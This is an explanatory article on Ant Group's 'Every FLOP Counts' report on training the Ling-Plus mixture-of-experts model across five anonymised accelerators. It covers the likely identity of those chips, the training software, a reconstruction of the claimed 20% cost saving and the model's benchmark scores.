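# Ant Group's "Every FLOP Counts": training a 300-billion-parameter model without premium GPUs

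## What did Ant Group claim, and which chips did it use?

*Every FLOP Counts* is a technical report on the training of two large language models, Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. The Ling team at Ant Group published it in March 2025, and its pages also carry the title *Ling Technical Report* (2025). Ant is a payments company in Hangzhou, best known for the Alipay app. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, owns a third of it, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant's Profit Grew 10% After AI, Global Expansion* (2025). The team's main claim is that a company can train a model of about 300 billion parameters on lower-performance chips, spend about 20% less on computing than it would with high-performance ones, and get a model of comparable quality. Later that month, journalists began to describe the result as a success for Chinese-made chips, but in the paper the team labels the chips only as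 Devices A to E and does not give their makers or countries of origin.

### Training and the chips it needs

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, sets these parameters. Software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOPs.

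Accelerators are chips built for this arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. Makers quote an accelerator's peak speed in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second). A real training run reaches only a share of that peak, called its utilisation, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

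Both Ling models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). Most of the parameters are in many small sub-networks, called experts, and a trained router picks a few experts to process each token. Ling-Plus has 290 billion parameters but activates only 28.8 billion, about a tenth, for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the activated parameters, but the model needs enough memory to hold all 290 billion.

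A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per activated parameter per token. By that rule, Ling-Plus, which Ant trained on 9 trillion tokens, needed about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fastest chip in Ant's table would take about fifty years to do this, even running constantly at peak speed. Companies therefore train such models on thousands of accelerators at once, so a shortage of good ones is a serious obstacle.

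### Why Chinese firms were short of the best chips

By early 2025, most developers wanted to train models on Nvidia's H100 or its close relative, the H800. These are the "premium GPUs" in the paper's title, and US export controls kept both out of China.

The controls came in two steps. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that reached both a computing threshold and a data-transfer threshold. The computing threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The data-transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes per second exchanged with other chips. Nvidia's A100, an older training chip with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,992 and also reached the second threshold. The newer H100 exceeded both by a wider margin.

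Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed for AI work but had slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the licence requirement as well. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with plenty of memory, fast links and about 15% of the H100's peak speed. A Chinese company that wanted H100s or H800s in early 2025 had to use stock from before the rules, rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips.

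### The claim in the paper

Ant's team pre-trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens "across five distinct hardware configurations". Of these tokens, 5.5 trillion were English, 2.5 trillion were code and 1 trillion were Chinese. Ling-Lite, the smaller model, has 16.8 billion parameters and activates 2.75 billion of them.

The cost figures cover only pre-training. Training on a trillion tokens would cost an estimated 6.35 million yuan on Device D, the fastest chip in the table, and 5.08 million, or 20% less, on "a lower-specification hardware system". The team does not specify which of the other devices the cheaper system used. It judges the finished model comparable to others of its scale, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a late-2024 version of DeepSeek-V2.5.

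The five devices appear in the paper's first table, in descending order of availability:

| Device | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Cost per hour (yuan) | FP8 support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | no |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | no |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | no |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | yes |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | yes |

FP8, in the last column, is a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. A chip that supports it can do more operations per second and fit a larger model into the same memory.

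### Putting names to the devices

Few accelerators have the same combination of speed, memory and FP8 support, so these details narrow the candidates considerably. Ant's own engineers provide better evidence for the identities of Devices C and E.

A second table in the paper compares how fast the finished models generate text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and with Flood, Ant's own program for the same purpose. On one Device E, Ling-Lite produced 4,355 tokens per second with vLLM and 5,869 with Flood. On one Device C, the figures were 3,576 and 5,451. *FLOOD* (Zhao, Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the public documentation for Ant's program, gives the same four numbers but names the hardware as an H20 for the first pair and an A100 for the second. A third pair, for Ling-Plus on eight chips, also matches exactly, with eight H20s in place of eight Device Es. Two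 of the people credited with Flood, Yao Zhao and Longfei Li, are also on the paper's author list. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but identifying Device E as the H20 and Device C as the A100 is still an inference.

Published specifications support the same conclusion. The A100 has the same peak speed as Device C, 312 TFLOP/s, and comes in an 80 GB version. It also lacks FP8, a format that Nvidia introduced with the later Hopper generation, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models. The A800 would fit the row equally well, because it differs from the A100 only in its links, which the table doesn't cover. Device E has 96 GB of memory, the same as the H20, and its speed is within one TFLOP/s of the H20's.

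Device D is almost certainly an H100 or an H800. Ant's table lists its 16-bit peak as 989 TFLOP/s, and *Performance and Power* (2024), a benchmark study of accelerators, gives 990 for the H100. No other row in Ant's table is close to that figure. The table can't be used to tell the two chips apart because they have the same memory and the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The H800 is more likely because Ant is based in Hangzhou, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023.

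The best candidate for Device A is Huawei's Ascend 910B, though the match is less exact. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910B* lists the chip with 64 GB of memory, no FP8 and a peak of 320 TFLOP/s. The memory and number format match the table, but the speed is 50 TFLOP/s too low. Huawei has sold the 910B in more than one speed grade, which may explain the gap. Device A is also the most available of Ant's five chips, which is consistent with an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. The main alternative, the MI250 from the American company AMD, is closer in speed at 362 TFLOP/s but has 128 GB of memory, twice as much as Device A.

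Device B is the hardest to identify. It may be the PPU, an accelerator made by Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the PPU has 96 GB of memory, the same as Device B. But the PPU seems to be faster than Device B, which is listed at 120 TFLOP/s. Caixin Global places the PPU's performance between those of the H20 and the A800, which on peak arithmetic would mean 148 to 312 TFLOP/s. Wccftech, a hardware news site, puts T-Head's next chip at 600 TFLOP/s and three times the performance of its predecessor, which implies about 200 TFLOP/s for the earlier chip. Ant may have used an early version of the PPU or given a cautious figure for it, or Device B may be a different chip.

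If these matches are right, three of the five devices are Nvidia's, and one of those three is a premium GPU. The phrase "without premium GPUs" in the title would then describe what Ant's team believe is possible, since the run included some. They also report separate test scores for Ling-Plus on Device A and on Device D, so they used the premium chip and didn't just list its price. The paper doesn't give the share of the 9 trillion tokens that each device processed, so Device A could have handled nearly all of them or a small fraction.

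The table lists Device E last in order of availability, below Device D. This doesn't quite fit this reading, because in March 2025 Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers the H20 but not the H800. The order may reflect what Ant had in its own data centres. The match between Device E and the H20 is close enough to outweigh this discrepancy.

### What reporters added

The claim that Ant used Chinese chips came from *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips* (Chen, 2025), a Bloomberg article published on 24 March 2025 and also carried by Fortune. Chen took the cost figures from the paper, rounding 5.08 million yuan to 5.1 million, but the information about who made the chips came from people who asked not to be named. They said Ant had used domestic chips, including some from Alibaba and Huawei, and had obtained results similar to those from Nvidia chips like the H800. One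 added that Ant still used Nvidia for AI development but now relied mostly on alternatives for its latest models. Ant declined to comment.

Ant disclosed more a day later. It told the state-owned newspaper China Daily that it had used domestically produced chips to train its models and cut computing costs by around 20% (Fan, 2025, *Ant Group leverages domestic chips to cut AI training costs*). It said it had also used Nvidia's chips. Ant's statement about domestic chips is consistent with the match between Device A and the Ascend 910B. However, Fan does not name specific chips or give the proportions used, and refers to Ant's models in general rather than to Ling-Plus specifically.

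Other outlets then dropped the qualifications. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, credited Bloomberg but left out that its sources were anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Ant Group reportedly reduces AI costs 20% with Chinese chips* opens by saying Ant "announced" the achievement, and mentions a source only in the next sentence. Keegan's *Ant Group boasts of breakthrough with new fast, cheap Chinese AI models* presents the training on Alibaba and Huawei chips as fact, and as the most important one. Trivium China's *Ant Group lowers compute costs with new model* (2025), a briefing for people who follow Chinese policy, departs furthest from the original by attributing the claim about "domestic GPUs" to the paper itself.

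The idea that Ant trained Ling-Plus on largely domestic hardware therefore depends on one anonymous person's remark to Chen, which doesn't fully support it. The alternatives include AMD's chips as well as Chinese ones, so "mostly alternatives" could be true with Chinese chips in the minority. "Latest models" also may not mean Ling-Plus, which Ant had already finished. The mention of AMD is hard to reconcile with the table, where no row looks like an AMD accelerator. The MI250 has too much memory, and so does the newer MI300X, which has 192 GB according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025). Either the person was describing other work at Ant or some of the matches above are wrong.

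Fan's report also gives the 20% a different meaning, describing it as the saving from using Chinese chips. Ant's team compared Device D with a lower-specification system, which was not necessarily Chinese, because Nvidia's own A100 and H20 are both slower and cheaper than the H800.

Ant kept using Nvidia chips afterwards. *Every Activation Boosted* (October 2025) describes a much larger successor, Ling-1T. Ant trained every model in that family entirely in FP8, which Devices A and B do not support, and measured baseline training speed on 2,016 Hopper GPUs. These were American chips, but they may not have been premium ones, because the Hopper generation includes the H20 as well as the H100 and H800.

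## How was one model trained on different kinds of chip?

Some of the methods in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reduce the arithmetic that a model needs. These would save just as much money for a company that used only H100s. The rest is software that lets engineers run the same training job on chips with different speeds, memories and programming tools. That software matters more to the claim about training without premium GPUs, and Ant's team had some of their hardest problems with it.

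### The design of the model

In a dense language model, the ordinary kind, every token passes through the same feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these networks with a set of experts. When a token reaches the experts, the model represents it as a list of numbers, h. The router R computes a score for each expert from h, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights, p, that add up to one. Only the k experts with the largest weights process the token. The output, o, is the weighted sum of their results Eᵢ(h):

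p = softmax(R(h))

o = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

Ant's team used more and smaller experts than the original MoE design, keeping their total size the same, so that each could specialise more narrowly. Small experts could use up their capacity on general skills that every token needs, so the team added one shared expert, which processes every token without going through the router. Its output is added to the combined output of the routed experts: o′ = o + E_shared(h).

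Early in training, a router may by chance send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn faster and attract still more tokens, and the chips that hold them can run out of memory. Some MoE models discard the tokens that an overloaded expert can't take. Ant's team kept every token so as not to waste data, which made an even spread more important. They added a penalty to the training loss for uneven use of the experts, and another, the z-loss, that discourages extreme router scores. They also made the routing random at the start and let the randomness fade:

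ŝ = α s + (1 − α)(μ + σ ε), where α = min(i/W, 1)

Here s denotes the router's learned scores, μ and σ their running mean and standard deviation, ε random noise, i the current training step, and W the length of the warm-up in steps. The router starts with pure noise at step 0, which spreads tokens evenly across the experts, and uses only the learned scores from step W onwards.

The last change affects the output layer, which turns the model's final list of numbers, h, into a score for every possible next token. In early experiments the size of this output became unstable. The team's fix, NormHead, divides the layer's weights H by their overall size, so the output is (H/‖H‖₂)h and the scores can't grow just because the weights have grown. The team reports that this made training much more stable, but gives no measurements with and without it.

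### How much compute the design saves

To compare MoE with dense models, Ant's team trained small models of both kinds on compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget they took the lowest training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They fitted a curve of loss against compute for each design. On average, the MoE models needed about a third as much compute as the dense models to reach the same loss.

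The team also reports that the advantage grows with scale, from about 3 times at 10²¹ FLOP to more than 3.5 times at 10²⁴. Both budgets are larger than any the team tested, and the second is more than 1,000 times larger, so both figures are extrapolations. Ling-Plus took even more compute to train, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the team had no dense model of that size to compare it with.

Tian, Chen and colleagues, also from Ant's Ling team, later tested the trend more thoroughly in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained over 300 models and again found that the advantage grows with compute and as the share of active experts falls. They predicted from their fitted curves that one very sparse design would give a saving of more than seven times. To check this, they trained a 17.5-billion-parameter MoE model, with 0.85 billion activated, and a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same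 trillion tokens. The MoE model ended with a slightly lower loss.

That MoE run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per activated parameter per token. The run is good evidence that the trend continues well past the small experiments, but it used only about 1/300 of Ling-Plus's compute. Its model was also sparser, activating about 5% of its parameters compared with 10% for Ling-Plus, so the sevenfold figure doesn't apply to Ling-Plus.

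The first experiments suggested that MoE and dense models follow similar rules for batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). With more data, Tian and colleagues found instead that large MoE runs do better with bigger batches and slightly lower learning rates, which they attribute to each expert learning from only part of a batch.

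Using fewer FLOP also doesn't automatically save time. In *Every Activation Boosted*, the Ling team acknowledges that its later, sparser design has no performance advantage over dense models without extra engineering. For Ling-1T, that engineering raised utilisation from 16.9% to 31.4%.

### Moving a run between clusters

Engineers can train one model on several kinds of chip either by running the different chips on the same job at once or by stopping the job on one cluster and resuming it on another. Ant's team writes mostly about migrating and switching, which suggests that Ling-Plus moved from cluster to cluster, but they publish no timeline of the run.

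To move a run, engineers save a checkpoint (a complete record of the training state), copy it to the new cluster and restart from it. AdamW, the algorithm that updated Ling-Plus's parameters, keeps two running averages for each parameter. The checkpoint has to include these as well as the parameters themselves, roughly 870 billion numbers in total.

The new cluster may also need different training software. Chip makers write their own versions of the basic operations, and the ones MoE models depend on, such as sorting tokens by expert and exchanging them between chips, may be missing or behave differently. DLRover, Ant's open-source training system, gives engineers a common way to launch jobs in DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, two widely used training frameworks, or in a chip maker's own version of Megatron, but it doesn't remove the numerical differences between chips.

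DLRover includes a profiler, XPUTimer, which finds slow or stuck chips. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it under its newer name, *Flare*. A conventional profiler records too much for engineers to leave it running. On one job with 512 H800s, it wrote 5.5 GB of logs per training step. XPUTimer times only the operations that dominate training, mainly matrix multiplications and transfers between chips, and a few common causes of delay. It writes about 1.5 MB per chip per step, and in a test on 1,024 H800s it slowed language-model training by an average of 0.43%.

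When chips stop responding while passing data around a ring, the tool checks how far each one got, and the link with the least progress is probably at fault. In tests this took between half a minute and just over five minutes, while the usual search can take more than half an hour on a thousand GPUs.

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia hardware. Cui and colleagues also ran the profiler on 450 NPUs, accelerators built specifically for AI, and measured a slowdown of less than 0.5%. But these NPUs were compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the method for finding broken links still needed more work on them. The same paper describes an Ant training job on nearly 1,900 H800s, which supports the view that Device D is the H800.

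Storage also varied between clusters, because each provider supplied its own. To deal with this, Ant used PCache, a storage system that pools the solid-state drives already inside the training machines. On 512 accelerators, PCache saved a checkpoint in 90 seconds, compared with 240 for GPFS, an established file system for large clusters. If a job paused once an hour to save, the faster system would save about 4% of its running time.

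Babel, a companion program, copies datasets and checkpoints between clusters. It listed 190 million files in parallel in about ten minutes, while listing them one by one took over six hours. It can also check a 100 GB file in about three seconds by sampling parts of it. Sampling could miss damage elsewhere in the file, although the team reports no loss of accuracy.

### EDiT: training without waiting for the slowest chip

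In ordinary parallel training, each group of chips processes its own part of a batch, and the groups average their results before every update. One slow machine therefore delays all the others at every step. EDiT, a method from Ant, lets the groups train separately for longer and combine their results less often. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *EDiT*, set out the procedure:

1. Chips with fast links between them, usually those in one machine, share a copy of the model. Other machines hold their own copies.
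2. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, each copy trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, which was 128 in the main experiments.
3. The system measures how far each copy has moved from the last shared version. It drops a copy's update if the change is more than three standard deviations above that copy's recent average. If it drops them all, training returns to the last shared version.
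4. The system averages the remaining updates, giving less weight to larger ones. If Gᵢ is the size of the update from copy i, its weight is exp(−Gᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(−Gⱼ) over all copies. The system then caps the size of the average and uses it to update the shared model.

The system carries out steps 3 and 4 one layer at a time, at the start of the next pass through the model. While the chips compute one layer, the system fetches the next one over the links, so synchronising adds little delay.

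When each round has a fixed number of steps, fast machines still have to wait at the end for slow ones. Cheng and colleagues added a timed version, A-EDiT, in which every copy of the model trains for a set period, such as ten minutes, and completes as many steps as it can. No machine then waits longer than the slowest one takes to finish a single step.

They tested both versions on dense models of up to 7 billion parameters, using as many as 64 A100s. To imitate slow hardware, they paused one machine for a few seconds at each step. The table gives the resulting speeds for the 7-billion-parameter model, in TFLOP/s per chip.

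| Condition | Ordinary training | EDiT | A-EDiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 226 | 237 | 237 |
| 4.5-second delay, random machine | 115 | 209 | 215 |
| 4.5-second delay, always the same machine | 116 | 118 | 223 |

A cluster with mixed chips would resemble the last row, since the slower chips are always slow. Plain EDiT barely helps there, while A-EDiT keeps almost all of its speed but may reduce the model's quality. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with A-EDiT averaged 43.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for ordinary training and 44.8 for plain EDiT. Cheng and colleagues say that slow machines harm the model and leave that problem to future work. Their tests show that the method tolerates delays, but mixed hardware requires more than that, and the tests included neither mixed chips nor MoE models.

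In the introduction to *Every FLOP Counts*, Ant's team writes that EDiT can cut training time by up to 66.1%, but the technical section gives 66.1% as an increase in speed, which would cut the time by about 40%. The increase in speed is more likely to be correct, because the team derives it from a rate in steps per second. This figure is a projection for very large clusters, not a measurement of the Ling-Plus run.

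The team says it adopted EDiT but doesn't state how much of the Ling-Plus run used it. It may not have been much. EDiT needs an interval between synchronisations and a second set of update settings for the shared model, and the published Ling-Plus recipe lists neither. Ant's account of moving to Device A also mentions Megatron, whereas Cheng and colleagues built EDiT mainly for a different framework. The recipe may be incomplete, but there is little basis for crediting EDiT with the success of Ling-Plus.

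### Loss spikes

During training, the loss should fall gradually. In a loss spike, it suddenly jumps and then comes back down. Ant's team attributes most spikes to an unlucky combination of training data and the running averages that AdamW keeps, but faulty accelerators can also cause them. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. They are especially dangerous in an MoE model because they can upset the balance between experts, and the imbalance tends to get worse.

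When a spike appeared, the team skipped the update, saved the batch that triggered it and mixed that data back in later. If the spike returned, the software lowered the learning rate for that step. The team reports that these measures, together with the penalties on the router, gave a run with no wide spikes. Their loss curves from before and after the change show an improvement, but the team didn't measure its effect on the finished model.

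### Why the loss curves diverged

Moving between platforms caused a subtler problem. Before migrating, the team checked that basic operations and communication between chips gave the same results on each platform, apart from small rounding differences. These checks passed, but once large-scale training resumed, the loss followed a clearly different path on the new platform.

Some differences between chips' results are unavoidable. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) traces them to rounding and to the order in which chips carry out operations. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A router can magnify such differences, because when two experts' scores are close, a tiny change may send a token to a different expert. Small errors can also build up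 over the course of training, which took Ling-Plus roughly 245,000 updates for 9 trillion tokens at its full batch size of about 37 million tokens.

The team found problems besides rounding when it compared the two platforms module by module. It started with the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and fixed problems with how the software split matrices between chips, with the calculation of the extra penalties, and with some communication operations. It then compared the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, and found errors in how corrections reached them, particularly in the router. The team's example of a repaired loss curve comes from Device A, probably Huawei's Ascend 910B, running the chip maker's version of Megatron.

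Other developers have had the same problem. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which covers a model family from the state-owned operator China Telecom, describes a large divergence in loss between platforms before a training run on thousands of devices. The engineers there also had to match the model's settings, starting weights and data, and then compare the forward passes.

Methods have improved since. By October 2025, Ant's team had made reproducibility across platforms part of its engineering principles, according to *Every Activation Boosted*. With the method in *CertiSum* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 ended in the same state on both, bit for bit. That test covered fewer than a million tokens, so it doesn't show that the method is practical for a run like Ling-Plus.

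Much of the cost of changing chips therefore lies in software and engineers' time. Even changing the framework on the same chips can require extra engineering work. Cui and colleagues describe an Ant team that moved an 80-billion-parameter model to Megatron on H800s. The new framework split a large matrix into pieces of an awkward width, and the speed of the matrix operation fell by 65%. Engineers wrote a custom fix that widened the pieces from 8,484 to 8,512 columns, and the job's utilisation rose from 27% to 36%.

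Ant's team doesn't say how many hours it spent on this kind of work for Ling-Plus. A company that trains many models on a new chip can reuse the fixes, so the move is easier to justify than it would be for a single run.

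## Is the 20% saving real, and was the model as good?

The 20% saving is the difference between Ant's two estimates of the cost of training on a trillion tokens, 6.35 million yuan on Device D and 5.08 million on the cheaper system. *Every FLOP Counts* doesn't break down either estimate, but it gives enough data on the model and the chips to reconstruct most of the arithmetic. The hours, speeds and percentages below are calculated from that data and were not published by Ant.

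### Reconstructing the estimate

The rule of six FLOP per activated parameter per token counts a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to work out the correction. For a trillion tokens, it gives:

compute ≈ 6 × activated parameters × tokens

≈ 6 × (28.8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.73 × 10²³ FLOP

Device D's utilisation follows from its price and peak speed:

1. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours on one chip.
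2. To do 1.73 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, the chip must average 208 TFLOP/s.
3. Its peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so the implied utilisation is about 21%.

The formula is approximate, partly because it ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give fuller counts for several models, including two from their own company, DeepSeek. Compared with those counts, the formula is 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2, 11% too low for DeepSeek-V3 and 10% too high for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. A similar error for Ling-Plus would change the implied utilisation of every device by the same proportion, so the comparison between devices would still hold.

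A figure of 21% is fairly ordinary. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

### Where the saving could come from

The table compares the devices by the price of their peak speed. The last column gives the utilisation at which each device would process a trillion tokens for 5.08 million yuan.

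| Device | Yuan per hour for 1,000 TFLOP/s of peak speed | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18.9 | 18% |
| D | 27.8 | 26% |
| C | 32.1 | 30% |
| B | 37.5 | 35% |
| E | 38.4 | 36% |

Device A is the only device that costs less than Device D per unit of peak speed, by about a third. If both ran at 21% utilisation, training on a trillion tokens with Device A would cost about 4.3 million yuan. If the cheaper system used only Device A, it ran at about 18% utilisation, and the lower utilisation cancelled part of its price advantage.

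Devices B, C and E could produce the saving only if they ran at much higher utilisation than Device D, which is possible because a slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy. The paper doesn't name the cheaper system's chips, so the saving may come from Device A's price, better utilisation on the others, or both. The precision of the figures is also uncertain, because 5.08 is exactly 80% of 6.35 and the team may have calculated the lower cost from a rounded percentage.

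Utilisation of 18% is plausible for Device A if that chip is Huawei's Ascend 910B. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 18.9% utilisation for a large MoE model on about 4,000 Ascend chips before Huawei's engineers tuned their software.

The cheaper system would also be slower or need more chips. Device A would take about 726,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Device D. On 5,000 chips, the size of another MoE job that Ant describes, training on the full 9 trillion tokens would take about 54 days on Device A and 17 on Device D.

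### How easily the saving disappears

Device D would match the cheaper system's cost if engineers raised its utilisation from 21% to about 26%. Ant's engineers reached 36% on similar hardware in their 80-billion-parameter job and 31.4% with Ling-1T, although *Every Activation Boosted* describes training Ling-1T in FP8, which Ling-Plus may not have used. Similar effort might have improved the cheaper chips too, but the 20% saving clearly depends on how well Ant had tuned its software for each device.

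The saving also disappears if Device D costs 22 yuan an hour instead of 27.5. Ant calls its prices "fair cost" and doesn't explain how it set them. Its price for Device D is about $3.80 an hour at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate Denain and Wu use. They assume an H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and even the top of that range is just under 22 yuan.

Chinese rental prices were falling when the paper appeared. According to TechSpot, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. That works out to a drop from about 31 yuan per GPU-hour to 13. At the peak price, Ant's cheaper system would have saved about 29%. At the later price, Device D would have been about 40% cheaper than Ant's system, unless rents for the other chips had also fallen.

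The fall in rents partly reflected overbuilding. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation that cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. But market rents may understate what a premium GPU was worth to Ant. The company needed its fastest chips to serve customers at busy times, so using them for training could have meant slower service or renting more chips.

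### What DeepSeek-V3 cost by the same measure

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it on premium H800 GPUs and published its training speed. It has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token, while Ling-Plus activates 28.8 billion. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At Ant's price for Device D, a trillion tokens would cost 4.95 million yuan, slightly less than on Ant's cheaper system, even though DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model.

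DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35% by the formula used for Ling-Plus. If Ant had reached that on Device D, training on a trillion tokens would have cost about 3.9 million yuan, 24% less than on the cheaper system. DeepSeek also based its cost estimate on a rent of two dollars an hour, a little over half of Ant's price.

Better software would help cheaper chips as well. Huawei's engineers raised utilisation to 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend chips by tuning the software and choosing a model design that suited the hardware. But developers calculate utilisation in different ways, so chip-hours are a safer basis for comparison. Zhao and colleagues give 38.9% for one DeepSeek run, or 43.7% if they count unused parts of the attention calculation, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another.

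Huawei's system processed up to 1.46 million tokens per second, which works out to about 1.14 million chip-hours per trillion tokens. At Ant's price for Device A, that would cost about 8 million yuan, some 60% more than DeepSeek-V3 on Device D. The two models have similar designs, each with 61 layers and eight routed experts active per token, though Huawei's is slightly larger, at 718 billion parameters. The comparison assumes that Device A is the Ascend 910B, but it suggests that a well-tuned H800 can be cheaper even at Ant's prices.

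Much of DeepSeek's advantage came from FP8 arithmetic, which Device A doesn't support, and from designing the model, software and network around the H800. Ant could not have copied all of this quickly. The H800's efficiency also doesn't help a company that can't get one. Even DeepSeek was short of them. Its network could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

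The 20% saving is therefore plausible given Ant's prices and software, but it doesn't show that lower-performance chips are generally cheaper for training. For a company with few premium GPUs, it may matter more that Ant could train the model without them.

### What the estimate seems to leave out

The saving of 1.27 million yuan per trillion tokens would come to about 11.4 million yuan ($1.6 million) over the full 9 trillion. The cheaper system would save money overall only if the extra cost of using it was lower than that.

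The largest extra cost was probably the time engineers spent moving the run to new chips. The team doesn't mention this work in its estimate, nor failed or repeated runs, the tests needed to match platforms, or the cost of copying data between clusters. The hourly prices may cover some of the electricity, storage and networking, but the team doesn't list what they include.

Research before the main run can cost far more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If Ant's spending followed a similar pattern, saving 20% on the final run alone would reduce the total by only about 2% to 5%. Ant could save more by running its experiments on cheaper chips too, but it doesn't say in the paper whether it did.

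### How good was Ling-Plus?

Ant tested Ling-Plus as a base model, straight after pre-training, and as a chat model, after further training to follow instructions. The scores and comparisons date from March 2025, and Ant has since released newer generations, including a 124-billion-parameter model listed in vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ling-3.0-flash*.

The cost claim covers only pre-training, so the base model is the fairer test of it. The table gives some of the base model's scores as percentages of correct answers.

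| Benchmark | Subject | Ling-Plus | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V2 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 81.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder questions of the same kind | 55.2 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 57.0 | 60.7 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 84.8 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 56.1 |
| C-Eval | knowledge, in Chinese | 90.9 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 68.6 |
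| WinoGrande | common sense | 78.0 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |

The Ling-Plus base model beat DeepSeek-V2 on 15 of the 18 benchmarks, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 15, and Qwen2.5-72B on only three. Many of the gaps with Qwen are small, but most favor Qwen, so "comparable" is slightly generous. However, Qwen's model is dense and needs more than twice as much arithmetic per token as Ling-Plus.

The chat model came closer to Qwen's, beating it on eight of 22 benchmarks, tying on one and losing on 13. It was strongest at tool use, the ability to call other software correctly. It scored 74.9 on BFCL-v2, a tool-use test, compared with 73.4 for Qwen and 62.2 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also led both on T-eval, another tool-use test, but not on a third, Nexus. It was weaker on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, where it scored 74.3 and Qwen scored 79.0.

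Ant also measured safety and unnecessary refusals. Ling-Plus gave safe answers to 89.5% of a sample of risky questions, compared with 92.5% for Qwen and 75.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5. On a set of harmless questions that models often refuse, Ling-Plus answered 90.2%, compared with 77.2% for Qwen. Its average over the four safety and refusal tests was the highest of the four models.

All these results come from Ant's own evaluation framework. For the base models, the team rewrote prompts and changed how it scored multiple-choice questions, because the usual methods gave unstable results early in training. It used the same settings for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But it developed those settings while training Ling, so they may suit Ling better than its competitors. The scores are also not directly comparable with other developers' published scores.

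The choice of competitors also makes Ling-Plus look better. The team acknowledges that Ling-Plus is weaker than DeepSeek-V3, then the leading open model, but leaves V3 out of the tables. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about twice as much compute as Ling-Plus. At Ant's prices, that pre-training would have cost about 73 million yuan, compared with 46 million for Ling-Plus on the cheaper system, mainly because Ling-Plus was smaller and was trained on less text.

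### Did the choice of chip affect the scores?

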